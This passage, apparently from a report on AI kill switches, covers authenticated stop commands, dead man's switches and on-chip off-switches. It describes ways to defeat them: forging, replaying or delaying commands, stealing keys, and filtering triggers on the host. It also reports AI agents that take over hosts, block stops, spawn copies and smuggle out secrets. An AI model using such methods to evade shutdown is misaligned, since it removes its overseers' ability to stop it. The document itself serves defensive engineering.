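The argument for erasing even that copy is strongest when the weights themselves are dangerous, for example because the model gives expert help with building biological weapons. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a year and a theft would cause $1 billion of harm. Keeping the model then has an expected cost of $10 million a year, twice the $5 million it is worth. The probability and the harm are both guesses, and better security might reduce the risk more cheaply than erasure, but repairing the payment agents would not reduce it.

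Only the theft in progress calls for a destruction command that works within seconds. In the other cases the system has already stopped, so staff can save the evidence, go to the machines and watch the drives being shredded.

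## Protecting commands against forgery, interception and replay

Anyone who can send the example firm's stop command can shut down its payments, and anyone who can send its resume command can restart agents that staff stopped for a good reason. The attacker might be a criminal seeking a ransom, or an agent that has taken over its host, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Either could try to forge a command, alter a genuine one in transit, replay an old one, or read one and learn that a stop is coming. An attacker might also block the command, which requires other defences because cryptography can't guarantee delivery.

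### What a forged command can do

The harm from a forgery depends on the command. In a 6G network, according to Kumar, a forged order to fall back to conventional software only deprives the network of its AI model. A forged switch or rollback can activate a poor model, although only one the operator has already approved as a candidate. A forged order to a matched pair of models can be more disruptive, since the phone and the network may end up with incompatible models.

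At the example firm, a forged throttle delays invoices and a forged pause costs about $50,000. A forged resume command is often worse, because staff think the agents are paused and may not check. If nobody checks for an hour, the agents make 36,000 payments, including about 360 duplicates. A forged request for a memory snapshot may go unnoticed. If the receiver sends the snapshot wherever the request specifies, the attacker gets live credentials and suppliers' bank details, so the firm should fix the destination in the receiver's settings. A forged destruction command costs $5 million. The receiver should therefore be strictest about resume, evidence and destruction commands, and can be a little more lenient about stops.

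An attacker who can falsify monitoring data may not need to forge a command. Kumar points out that false data can lead a network to issue a genuine but wrong command, or to keep a failing model that it should have replaced. The example firm's gateway pauses the agents after ten duplicates in ten minutes, so an attacker who can add ten false entries to its count can cause a $50,000 pause. The command will pass every check because it really comes from the firm. Deleting entries can also prevent a pause that the firm needs.

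The firm should protect monitoring reports the same way it protects commands. This doesn't help if an attacker has altered the gateway itself, which would then send properly protected reports of duplicates that never happened. The firm could detect these false reports by comparing them with the bank's records.

A faster channel may also have less protection. Mobile networks check configuration commands for tampering at a layer called PDCP, but not at the layers below it. The fast trigger that Kumar discusses would sit below PDCP, so it would need its own check. The separate path that the example firm should keep for its commands would need one too, since a private cable doesn't prove who is at the other end.

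### One command, field by field

Suppose the firm has one receiver on each of its ten hosts, responsible for the 20 agents there. At 11:02 a duty officer sends a stop command to each receiver. The command to host 7 looks like this:

| Field | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Command type | Forced stop | 1 byte |
| Target | Receiver 7, live payments system, the group of agents started at 08:00 | 16 bytes |
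| Issuer | Identifier of the duty officer's key | 8 bytes |
| Counter | 42 | 8 bytes |
| Time limit | Valid until 11:02:30 | 8 bytes |
| Authentication tag | A value calculated from all the other fields and a secret key | 16 or 64 bytes, depending on the method |

Stop and resume commands need separate codes. If one code switched the agents between running and stopped, an officer who resent it because the reply was lost would restart them.

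A command's target must refer to the same thing when the command arrives as when the officer sent it. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name, such as a file path, while a later step acts on whatever that name then refers to. Process numbers have this weakness because operating systems reuse them, so a stop command for process 4312 may end an unrelated program that has since received that number. The firm should use identifiers that it never reuses. The target should also specify the system, or an attacker could record a stop command during a drill on the test system and send it to the live one.

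In Commey's design, a program called a broker checks every request from an agent before carrying it out. It derives each sender's identifier from the sender's public key, so an agent can't impersonate another without that agent's private key.

A **counter** is a number that the issuer increases with every command so that the receiver can detect replays. A nonce, a random number that the issuer uses only once, serves the same purpose. The receiver has to store only the last counter value from each issuer, but it has to store every nonce until the command's time limit has passed. The advantage of nonces is that issuers who share a key don't need to agree on whose number comes next.

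**Time limit.** After this time the receiver should ignore the command, even if it has never seen it before.

If an attacker changes any field in a command, its authentication tag no longer matches, and computing a matching one requires the secret key. A 16-byte tag has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing the right one is infeasible.

A checksum detects accidental errors in a command but doesn't prevent forgery, because anyone can calculate it. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes this weakness in the protocol that sends brake commands by radio to a device on the last car of many American trains. The protocol relies on a checksum, so someone nearby with a software-defined radio could create valid commands and stop the train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. CISA knows of no attack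 that has used this flaw, and the rail industry is working on replacement equipment.

The whole command should travel in one message under one authentication tag. *Attacks on the Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (Preuß Mattsson, Fornehed and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can combine parts of two genuine messages in a protocol used by locks, sensors and other small devices. In its example, a server is ordered to imprison Valjean and then to promote Javert, and the attacker rearranges the pieces so that Valjean is promoted. An attacker who did the same with "destroy the test copy" and "pause the live system" might cause the receiver to destroy the live system.

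The sender and receiver also have to calculate the tag from identical bytes, since one extra space can make a genuine command fail the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, avoids this by sorting the fields and removing spaces before calculating the tag.

### The receiver's checks

| Order | Check | Attack it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message has the right length and format | Malformed messages meant to crash the receiver |
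| 2 | The issuer's key is on the list, and nobody has revoked it | Commands from strangers, or from a key the firm has reported stolen |
| 3 | The tag matches | Forgery and alteration |
| 4 | The target is this receiver and these agents | A genuine command diverted from another system |
| 5 | This issuer may send this type of command | A command beyond the issuer's authority, such as destruction by someone who may only request reports |
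| 6 | The counter is higher than the last one from this issuer | Replay |
| 7 | The time limit has not passed | A genuine command that the attacker held back |
| 8 | The receiver has saved the new counter to disk | Replay after a restart |

Only then does the receiver pass the command to the actuator.

The receiver has to check the tag before it updates the counter. Otherwise an attacker could send a forged message with the highest possible counter value, and the receiver would then reject every genuine command as old.

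If the receiver saves the counter before acting and crashes between the two steps, the stop won't have happened, but the receiver will treat an exact copy of the command as a replay. The issuer should therefore resend the stop with a new counter value.

Large systems may run several copies of a receiver to share the work. If the same command reaches two of them at once, each may find its nonce (single-use number) unused and accept the command. *aiAuthZ* prevents this with a shared record that checks a nonce and marks it as used in a single indivisible step.

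These checks take very little time. A request that does nothing takes a median of four milliseconds to pass through Commey's broker, which checks a signature, a nonce and a timestamp. The example firm's agents make a payment only every 100 milliseconds. Commey also tried 74 attacks on the system, and two succeeded. In both, the agent smuggled a secret out in messages to an address it was allowed to contact, so neither relied on forgery or replay. The 74 include recreations of ten publicly disclosed incidents, but Commey built both the defence and the test set, so other attackers may find weaknesses these tests missed.

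The receiver's reply needs protection too. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues describe how an attacker can hold back the reply to one command and deliver it as the reply to a later one. For example, an attacker could save the "done" from Monday's drill, block a real stop command on Tuesday and deliver Monday's "done" as the reply to it. To prevent this, the receiver should include the command's counter in its reply and protect the reply with a tag.

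### Why encryption alone proves nothing about the sender

Encryption hides a message but doesn't show who wrote it or whether anyone has changed it. Many ciphers combine each bit of the message with a bit from a secret sequence called the keystream. They use the exclusive-or operation, ⊕, which gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose the code for pause is 0001, the code for resume is 0010 and the keystream for that part of the message is 1011.

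- The issuer encrypts a pause command: 0001 ⊕ 1011 = 1010.
- The attacker guesses that it is a pause command and flips the two bits in which pause and resume differ: 1010 ⊕ 0011 = 1001.
- The receiver decrypts the result: 1001 ⊕ 1011 = 0010, which means resume.

The attacker has turned a pause into a resume without learning the key.

Encryption is even less use if outsiders have the key. Robots made by the Chinese company Unitree accept encrypted set-up messages over Bluetooth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the keys are hard-coded in the robots, and a security researcher published them in July 2025. One compromised robot can then take over others nearby without anyone's help. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a related problem. An attacker can obtain what is needed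 to decrypt Unitree's software updates, alter them and get a robot to trust the altered versions. In February 2026 this appeared to affect all the company's current products.

Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the receiver detect whether someone without the key has altered or forged it. The issuer encrypts the command and adds a tag, and the receiver discards the message if the tag doesn't match. In the example above, the tag would not have matched the message after the attacker changed it.

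Even then, Preuß Mattsson and colleagues note, anyone on the route can see the addresses and the length of each message, which may be enough to identify the command. If only stop commands are 57 bytes long, an agent watching the network can recognise one. The firm could make every message 64 bytes long and send one to each receiver every second, whether or not it has a command to give, so that an observer couldn't tell which message was the stop. This would take about 5.5 megabytes a day for each receiver.

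Keeping a stop command secret may not be worth the trouble if it takes effect within a second of being sent, because an agent that reads it has little time to react. Secrecy is more important for a stop scheduled hours ahead, because an agent could use those hours to start copies of itself elsewhere.

### Delayed commands, wrong clocks and lost counters

A counter prevents an attacker from using a command twice, but it doesn't show when the issuer sent it. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues illustrate this with an attack on a door lock, which would also work on the payment agents. Suppose a duty officer sends resume command 41, and an attacker holds it back. The officer gets no reply and sends command 42, which restarts the agents. An hour later the duplicates return, and the officer pauses the agents with command 43. The attacker then releases command 41, which restarts the agents because it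 hasn't been used before.

Some protocols would accept a restart command that arrives after a later pause command, because they allow messages to arrive out of order. DTLS, which is widely used to protect traffic between small devices, keeps a window of 64 message numbers by default and accepts any message in that window that it hasn't already received. A firm's AI agents would then restart while everyone there believed they were paused.

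A receiver that accepts only rising numbers would reject command 41 if a higher number had already arrived. But if the officer had sent only that one resume command, no higher number would have arrived, and the receiver would accept the command whenever the attacker released it, unless its time limit had passed.

Time limits work only if the issuer's and receiver's clocks agree. An ordinary, uncorrected computer clock may drift by 50 parts per million, or about 4.3 seconds a day. If commands are valid for 30 seconds and the receiver's clock runs fast at that rate, after a week the receiver will reject every command, including genuine stops. If its clock runs slow, it will accept commands that expired up to 30 seconds earlier. An attacker can cause the same errors by imitating the time server or radio signal that sets the clock. Commey's broker also uses a 30-second window, but it runs on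 the same computer as the agent and shares its clock, while the example firm's ten hosts and the duty officer's laptop have separate clocks.

The internet standard written by Amsüss, Preuß Mattsson and Selander, in *RFC 9175*, contains a method that needs only the receiver's clock. The receiver initially refuses the command and replies with a challenge, a value that it has just generated. The issuer sends the command again, this time with the challenge included and a new tag. If the receiver generated the challenge at time *t*₀ and the command comes back at time *t*₁, the receiver accepts it when:

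*t*₁ − *t*₀ < *T*

*T* is the longest delay the firm will accept. The issuer couldn't have included the challenge before *t*₀, so the command must have been issued after *t*₀. If the extra exchange takes a tenth of a second, the agents make one more payment during that time.

The challenge can also contain a count of events. For example, the receiver might count every change between running and paused, and require a resume command to include the current count. The command then works only if nobody has paused the agents since the issuer last checked.

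Challenges need a connection that works in both directions, so an attacker could prevent a stop by blocking the receiver's replies. Blocking a resume or destruction command this way is usually tolerable, because the agents stay paused or the model stays in storage, but blocking a stop is not. The firm should therefore require a challenge for resume and destruction commands but rely on only the counter and time limit for a stop.

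A receiver can also lose its counter. If it keeps the last number only in memory, it starts again from zero after a restart, and any recorded command that hasn't expired will work again. Restoring the receiver from a backup causes the same problem, because it brings back an older number. Commey's broker saves every accepted nonce to disk and rejects any request signed before the broker last started. If a stop command arrives during a restart, the issuer therefore has to send a new one. *RFC 9175* also allows a device to use a challenge after a restart to establish which number should come next.

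If the issuer loses its counter, it starts again from 1, and the receivers reject everything it sends. The firm might not discover this until an emergency. To prevent these rejections, the issuer can use the time in milliseconds as its counter, which keeps rising as long as nobody sets the clock back.

Reusing a counter value can also break the encryption. ChaCha20-Poly1305, a common form of authenticated encryption, needs a different nonce for every message encrypted with the same key, and many systems use the counter as the nonce. If an issuer sends two different messages with the same key and nonce, an attacker can learn how they differ and may be able to forge further messages with that nonce.

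### Shared keys and signatures

With authenticated encryption, the issuer and the receiver usually share a secret key, so anything that can check a command can also create one. With a digital signature, the issuer signs the command with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key, which can't create signatures.

| | Shared-key authenticated encryption | Digital signature |
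|---|---|---|
| Key at the receiver | Secret | Public |
| What a thief can do with that key | Forge commands to every receiver that uses it | Check signatures |
| What the firm must prevent at the receiver | Anyone reading or replacing the key | Anyone replacing the key |
| Size of the tag or signature | 16 bytes with ChaCha20-Poly1305 | 64 bytes with Ed25519 |
| Does it hide the command? | Yes | No, so secrecy needs encryption as well |
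| What it proves about the sender | The sender had the shared key | The sender had one particular private key |

Suppose the firm puts the same secret key in all ten receivers, and an agent takes over one host and reads the key. When staff stop the agents on the other nine hosts, that agent can use the key to send those hosts a valid resume command, and their 180 agents will go back to making 540 payments a minute.

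This has happened with much simpler products. Philips encrypted and authenticated software updates for its smart lamps, but used the same key for every lamp of a given type. Researchers recovered the key within days, using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars, and could then install any software they liked on all lamps of that type.

Signatures are a better choice than shared keys for the example firm. In Commey's threat model, the attacker has every public key, and this does not weaken the design. Signatures take more computing, but the difference is negligible on a server. Shared keys make more sense on a chip with very little space, or where a message has to be very short.

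A public key still needs protection from replacement, because an attacker who installs a different one in the receiver can sign commands that the receiver will accept. An attacker can also get commands accepted by changing the receiver's software so that it skips the signature check. *FAARM* (2025) reports that small control processors inside GPUs typically load their software from the host without checking whether anyone has altered it. Attackers may also reinstall an old version with a known flaw, or change the software after it is checked but before it runs. A receiver on one of these processors needs a software check that starts from code nobody can rewrite, as many ordinary processors already have.

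### Looking after the keys

If a system has to use shared keys, the issuer should share a different key with each receiver. An agent that took over one host could then forge commands only to the receiver on that host, which it could probably disable anyway. *aiAuthZ* applies the same idea to people by giving every user a separate secret key. The issuer still has to hold every receiver's key, or a master key from which it can derive them, so its computer becomes the main target.

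The firm should keep its private signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs commands without releasing the key. An intruder on the issuer's computer may be able to get commands signed while connected to the module, but can't copy the key. Many modules erase their keys if someone opens the case, and any module can fail. The firm therefore needs a second signing key in another building, and the receivers should already have the matching public key. Otherwise, nobody could send a stop command if the first key were lost.

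Replacing a key can disable the stop just as easily. The firm should install the new public key alongside the old one on every receiver, then send each receiver a harmless status request signed with the new key. It can remove the old key once all ten have replied. If host 7 is switched off during the change and staff remove the old key from the issuer, host 7 will not recognise any command when it restarts.

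Only a separate root key, which the firm keeps offline, should be able to authorise new keys. If the everyday signing key could authorise its own replacement, anyone who stole it could install a new key and lock the firm out of its own receivers.

When the firm learns that somebody has stolen a key, it has to tell every receiver to stop accepting that key. *Mandato* (2026), a system that gives agents signed and limited permissions, distributes signed revocations to every point that checks permissions. A checkpoint refuses requests if its revocation information is older than a set limit. This rule is sensible when an agent asks to pay an invoice, but a receiver that followed it would refuse to stop the agents if it lost contact with the revocation list for longer than the limit.

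The earlier comparison of costs suggests that a receiver with an out-of-date list should instead obey a correctly signed stop and alert staff, but refuse resume, evidence and destruction commands until it has a current list. The receiver can't be sure that the stop comes from the firm. But the comparison put the threshold for a pause at a 2.4% probability of a real fault, so refusing the stop makes sense only if more than 97% of such commands are false alarms or come from thieves.

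### A kill switch inside the GPU

All the receivers described so far are software on a host, and an agent that takes over the host may be able to disable them. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, puts the receiver on the GPU itself. A trusted monitor outside the system sends a 64-byte trigger protected with ChaCha20-Poly1305. A module on the chip checks the trigger against a stored secret key and a replay counter, then disables or slows the GPU's computing.

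The module has no software interface an attacker could use to bypass it. It monitors the data the GPU writes to memory, at a point after the caches where the operating system and the model can't see it, and acts when it detects a valid trigger.

A 64-byte trigger has little room for cryptographic data. In the standard form of ChaCha20-Poly1305, the tag takes up 16 bytes and the nonce 12, so a trigger containing both has 36 bytes left for everything else. An Ed25519 signature would take up all 64 bytes.

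Forzani wrote the design in RTL, a circuit description that engineers can simulate and build from, and tested it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module accepted genuine triggers and rejected replayed ones. Checking a trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly 1.4 microseconds at one gigahertz. The cryptographic module would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. So neither the delay nor the chip area is a good reason to leave authentication out of such a switch. However, both test designs are much simpler than a data-centre accelerator, so the tests don't show how hard it would be to integrate the module into one.

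The tests also confirmed what Forzani calls "toggle semantics", which presumably means that one valid trigger turns the restriction on and the next turns it off. If so, a replayed stop command would act as a resume command, and the replay counter would be the only protection. The counter and the disabled state would have to survive a power cut, or someone could undo the stop by switching the machine off and on. Separate codes for stop and resume would be safer.

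The design also relies on the monitor being secure, because anyone who takes it over can send valid triggers that the chip can't tell from the owner's. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a follow-up paper by a Princeton team (Ma and Forzani, 2026), makes explicit a further assumption that the attacker can't alter the chip's circuits, though they may control the host's software and may even have physical access to the chip.

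That assumption is not enough to protect a stored secret key, because an attacker may be able to read the key without altering anything. The researchers who attacked the Philips lamps worked out the key from signals that a lamp gave off while using it, without opening the chips' protected memory. If a manufacturer put the same secret key in every GPU, an attacker who recovered it from one could send triggers to all of them.

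*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that uses public keys to check signed licences authorising its use. Random nonces prevent anyone from replaying an old licence. Each accelerator contains thousands of independent security blocks, so an attacker can't defeat the switch by disabling a single circuit.

Ma and Forzani simulated how a switch could slow a GPU after a valid trigger by reducing resources such as the size and speed of its shared cache. Cutting a resource to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80%, depending on the resource and the task. They expect most of the delay before the switch operates to come from checking the trigger, since the switch itself takes one cycle. Performance then takes between 5,000 and 80,000 cycles to settle at the lower level, so a check of 1,376 cycles would add little to the total.

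The trigger still has to reach the GPU's memory, and an attacker who controls the host's software could recognise it and filter it out. Forzani also developed a way to disguise the trigger as ordinary sentences. It is encoded in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent meaning, and recovering it requires a full run of a model. Forzani found that the disguise is imperfect. The sentences are unusual enough for software to detect by measuring how predictable each one is to a language model, and the program that decodes them behaves differently from a model doing normal work. An attacker who noticed either sign could discard the sentences or stop the program before the trigger reached the circuit that checks it.

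## Stopping a system that commands cannot reach

A signature shows who sent a stop command, but the command still has to arrive. An attacker can jam a radio link, cut a cable or flood the network with traffic. An agent that controls its host can discard the message before the receiver sees it. An attacker can also delay the message until it expires. If the example firm's stop command is valid for 30 seconds and an attacker holds it for 31, the receiver will reject it even though it is genuine.

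Ordinary faults, such as a crashed control server or a slow link between regions, can have the same effect. The duty officer can resend the command by another route and treat a missing acknowledgement as a failed stop. If two routes each fail 5% of the time, independently of each other, both fail 0.25% of the time. But a second route doesn't help against an agent that discards everything that reaches its host. Petrie describes a harder case, in which nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to AI chips because they are in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

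### Permission that runs out

A dead man's switch can stop a system that commands cannot reach, because it lets the system run only while permission keeps arriving. The name comes from machines that run only while someone holds a handle or pedal. On walk-behind lawn mowers sold in the US, for example, the blades must stop within three seconds of the user letting go. For an AI system, the permission can be a signed message that stays valid for a fixed authorisation period.

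The example firm could set up its gateway to pass payments to the bank only while it holds a current permission from a control server in another building. If staff switch off the control server, or something cuts the link, payments stop when the last permission expires. Each permission's validity period has to start when the server signs it, not when the gateway receives it, or an attacker could hold back a permission and use it later.

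The agents' five-minute credentials already work a little like this, but the credential service renews them automatically. They expire only if somebody can reach that service and stop the renewals.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies the idea to agents that start other agents. The parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and each sub-agent has to include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the heartbeat with a stored public key and its own clock, so it doesn't have to contact anyone. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats end and the sub-agents soon lose access. The longest they can keep it is:

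*W* ≤ *A* + *D* + *e*

*A* is the maximum age at which a service accepts a heartbeat, *D* is the time between heartbeats, and *e* allows for differences between clocks. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every ten seconds, which gives a worst case of 40 seconds. The example firm's agents could make 400 payments in that time.

In Deochake's tests, 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy all lost access within the limit. The paper's reported 90-fold improvement over OAuth 2.0, a common system for access tokens, assumes tokens that last an hour. The example firm's credentials last five minutes, only 7.5 times as long as 40 seconds.

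The method assumes that the operator can stop the parent, so the chain of permissions should begin at a machine that staff can always switch off by hand. It also assumes that nobody has stolen the parent's signing key. A thief could use the key to keep producing valid heartbeats. The operator would then have to send every service a message revoking the key, and an attacker could block those messages.

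Like revocation, a dead man's switch doesn't cancel work that a service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang give the example of a job that never checks its token again.

### A switch that someone built

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) tested a working dead man's switch on a scientific computing job with 16 processes. A security device attached to the computer signed the heartbeats that kept all 16 running. When the experimenters detached the device, the software ended every process, the first after 293 milliseconds. In earlier runs, the first process took between 285 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds to stop, because the software checked the device only about once a second.

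A safety mechanism that every agent depends on can also stop them all for a reason unrelated to their behaviour. This happened in the same project when 16 agents started at once and all tried to use the device. Its answers got lost, and all 16 halted although the device was genuine and working. The developers fixed this by having a single program on each machine communicate with the device.

### What an attacker gains by blocking the link

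| | Sent stop | Dead man's switch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually within seconds, if the command arrives | Up to the whole authorisation period |
| Reach | Any system the command can reach | Any system built to require permission, even if nobody can contact it |
| Accidental stops | A false alarm, a mistake or a forged command | Any of these, plus a long failure of the link, the clock or the sender |
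| Effect of blocking the link | The system keeps running | The system stops |

Blocking the permissions that a dead man's switch relies on gives no lasting benefit to an attacker who wants the payments to continue, but it lets one who wants to disrupt the business do so without forging anything. On the earlier figures, blocking the permissions would cost the firm about $50,000 for a needless pause, while blocking a stop command could leave it with $2 million of harm from a real fault. The firm should therefore accept the risk of disruption, though a hospital whose patients depend on a system might decide differently.

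The two methods work best together, because a stop command acts quickly and an expiring permission still stops the system if the command doesn't arrive. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes this combination for agents that deal with other companies. The other company's system refuses an agent once it receives notice that the agent's credential has been revoked, or once the credential expires.

The switch also must not depend only on a program that renews permission forever. In a 2003 train crash at Waterfall, Australia, the driver had died of a heart attack, but his body kept the dead man's pedal pressed down. A control server that renews permission automatically has the same weakness, because the agents continue if nobody is watching them. Many trains now also require the driver to respond to a regular signal. For agents, a design published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body,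 limits how many times an agent can renew a token. The example firm could let its server renew permissions for eight hours, then require the next duty officer to confirm that someone is on watch.

A forum post, *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, suggests putting a mechanical timer on the power supply of a group of AI chips. The timer would cut the power unless a person reset it. In the comments, one reader objects that whoever controls the timer could use it to blackmail an AI that wanted to keep running. Another points out that the timer would not affect copies running elsewhere. The second objection applies to any dead man's switch and is the main reason to build the switch into the chips.

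### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block would control something the chip needs in order to work, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on its address. The blocks would work independently:

1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero, so the block doesn't let its part of the chip work.
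2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuit. If the licence is valid, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until another valid licence arrives.

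The chip loses any remaining allowance when it loses power, whether because a thief unplugs it or because the owner has a power cut. The owner then needs new licences before restarting it.

The allowance is a number of operations, not hours, so an attacker can't extend it by slowing a clock. But a chip can sit idle with the power on and use its allowance much later. A licence meant to last one day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed.

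Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking the signature. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie also estimates that sending the nonces out would take about 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for roughly 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Either amount is small, but the owner of a data centre with no outside connections might worry that the messages could carry secrets out.

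Designers have some choice over what happens when a licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences whose expiry either shuts the chip down or leaves it running at reduced capacity. In Petrie's design, the blocks stop and the chip can no longer compute correctly. An operator would need software that saves work in progress before the allowance runs out.

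### Defences against someone who has the chip

The owner or a thief may have years alone with the hardware. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with about $1 billion to spend from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The design relies on having many blocks on each chip, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits the blocks control.

| Attack | Defence in Petrie's design |
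|---|---|
| Disturb the voltage or use a laser so that a block skips its check | Thousands of separate blocks, checks at random times, and detectors that reset the allowance |
| Edit the circuit with a focused beam of ions | Features too small for most such tools, with the security circuits right beside the ones they control |
| Run only calculations that avoid the blocks | An audit of the layout to make sure that blocks control every route |
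| Read a secret from the chip | Only a public key on the chip, which is of no use for signing licences |
| Hide a weakness in the chip during design or manufacture | Auditors take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips |
| Break the signature method | Several kinds of block on each chip, some using other cryptography or none |

The keys outside the chip also need protection. Someone who stole the authoriser's private key could approve unlimited use. If an attacker destroyed every copy of it, no chip could ever get another licence, and the dead man's switch would have the same effect as a destruction command. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. To cope with network failures, licences could last for days, and the authoriser could deliver replacements by satellite or on a storage device carried to the data centre.

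*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed putting the AI chip and a separate security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The security processor could block the chip unless it received a firmware update at a set interval, such as every three months. The tamper response, which erases secrets and can permanently disable the chip, would have no remote trigger. Nobody could then destroy the chip with a forged command, but the operator couldn't destroy it remotely either.

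### Objections from the 2026 assessment

Petrie's off-switch is only a design. Other engineers have made compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, but nobody has built a chip that combines them in this way. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 proposed ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated embedded off-switches "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also noted that nobody had tested them against physical attacks.

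Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against leaking information through power use. This seems right, but the design may still be workable. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of an H100's total. Cutting the number of blocks to 1,000 would bring the share back to 0.5%, and an attacker would still have to defeat most of them.

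The blocks are also spread across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary to protect them. An enclosed security processor is easier to protect, but the whole system then depends on it. Ansari also warns that attackers could learn a block's secrets by measuring its power use or radio signals. This matters for the variants that store a secret key. Petrie's main design stores none, so voltage attacks are the greater danger to it.

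Editing thousands of chips one by one would be too slow, even for a government with specialist laboratories. Ansari thinks such a government would more likely arrange for a hidden weakness to be added in the design or at the factory, so that every chip in a production run had it. Auditors who examine a sample might find an altered circuit, but a flaw in the approved design would look correct under a microscope.

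Other objections are political. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licence renewal as a pause button that governments or international bodies could use to halt AI development. Countries that import their chips may refuse to let a foreign authority switch those chips off, and better engineering wouldn't change that.

Introducing the switch would also take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If a manufacturer started in late 2026, the chips would be widespread around 2032 at the earliest. Chips already in data centres would not have the switch.

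Ansari argues that such a switch could still be useful if defeating it cost companies and criminals more than getting a licence, and if a government that tampered with its chips left evidence for inspectors to find. The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of published work, not on tests or a survey of engineers.

### How long permission should last

A longer authorisation period makes accidental stops rarer but gives a faulty system more time to do harm. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, measures that harm by multiplying an agent's rate of action by the time its permission lasts. An agent that makes 100 requests a second could make 6,000 unauthorised requests in a minute.

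Suppose the example firm's gateway tries to renew its permission every ten minutes, and each try has a 5% chance of failing. If the permission lasts long enough for *n* tries, it runs out by accident only when all *n* fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.05ⁿ.

| Authorisation period | Tries | Chance that every try fails | Average time between accidental stops | Most payments after a blocked stop |
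|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 5% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6,000 |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 1 in 400 | 3 days | 12,000 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 58 days | 18,000 |
| 60 minutes | 6 | 1 in 64 million | 1,280 years | 36,000 |

Sixty-four million hours is about 7,300 years. The average time between stops is shorter because a run of six failures can begin at any try, not just at the start of an hour.

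*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a message. This tolerates one lost heartbeat and a short delay. The rule suits a status display, where a mistake does little harm. But if the gateway stopped all of the firm's payments after two failed tries, it would do so by accident every three days.

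The figure of 1,280 years is far too optimistic because a single fault, such as a cut cable or an expired certificate on the control server, makes all six tries fail. One outage of more than an hour each year causes a yearly accidental stop of all 200 agents at once. A second control server helps only if it has its own power supply and network connection.

Trying more often protects against brief, unrelated failures much better than lengthening the period does. If the gateway tries every minute, it gets ten tries in a ten-minute period, and if failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. The firm can then choose the period mainly by how long its outages last.

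Suppose it has four outages a year longer than ten minutes, one of them longer than an hour. A ten-minute period then causes three more accidental stops a year than a 60-minute one, at a cost of $150,000. In return, it prevents up to 30,000 payments each time somebody blocks a stop. If that happens once in ten years, the shorter period costs $1.5 million for each blocked stop, or at least $50 for each payment prevented.

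An attacker who controlled the agents could make every payment fraudulent, and most invoices are probably for more than $50, so the shorter period would be worthwhile. If the only fault is that one payment in a hundred is a duplicate, the firm would pay $5,000 to prevent each duplicate, and it could probably recover most duplicate payments from its suppliers for less. The choice depends on whether the firm expects attackers or ordinary outages to block its stop commands.

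Licences that last for days are reasonable for chips, where the main aim is to make stolen hardware useless. Stopping the payment agents in time would require much shorter licences, because the agents can make 864,000 payments in a day.

### When the link is lost

Once permission runs out, the system has to do something safe without further instructions, and stopping immediately can be the wrong choice. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported that more than 100 driverless taxis stopped in one evening. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, so it is unclear whether a lost link was the cause.

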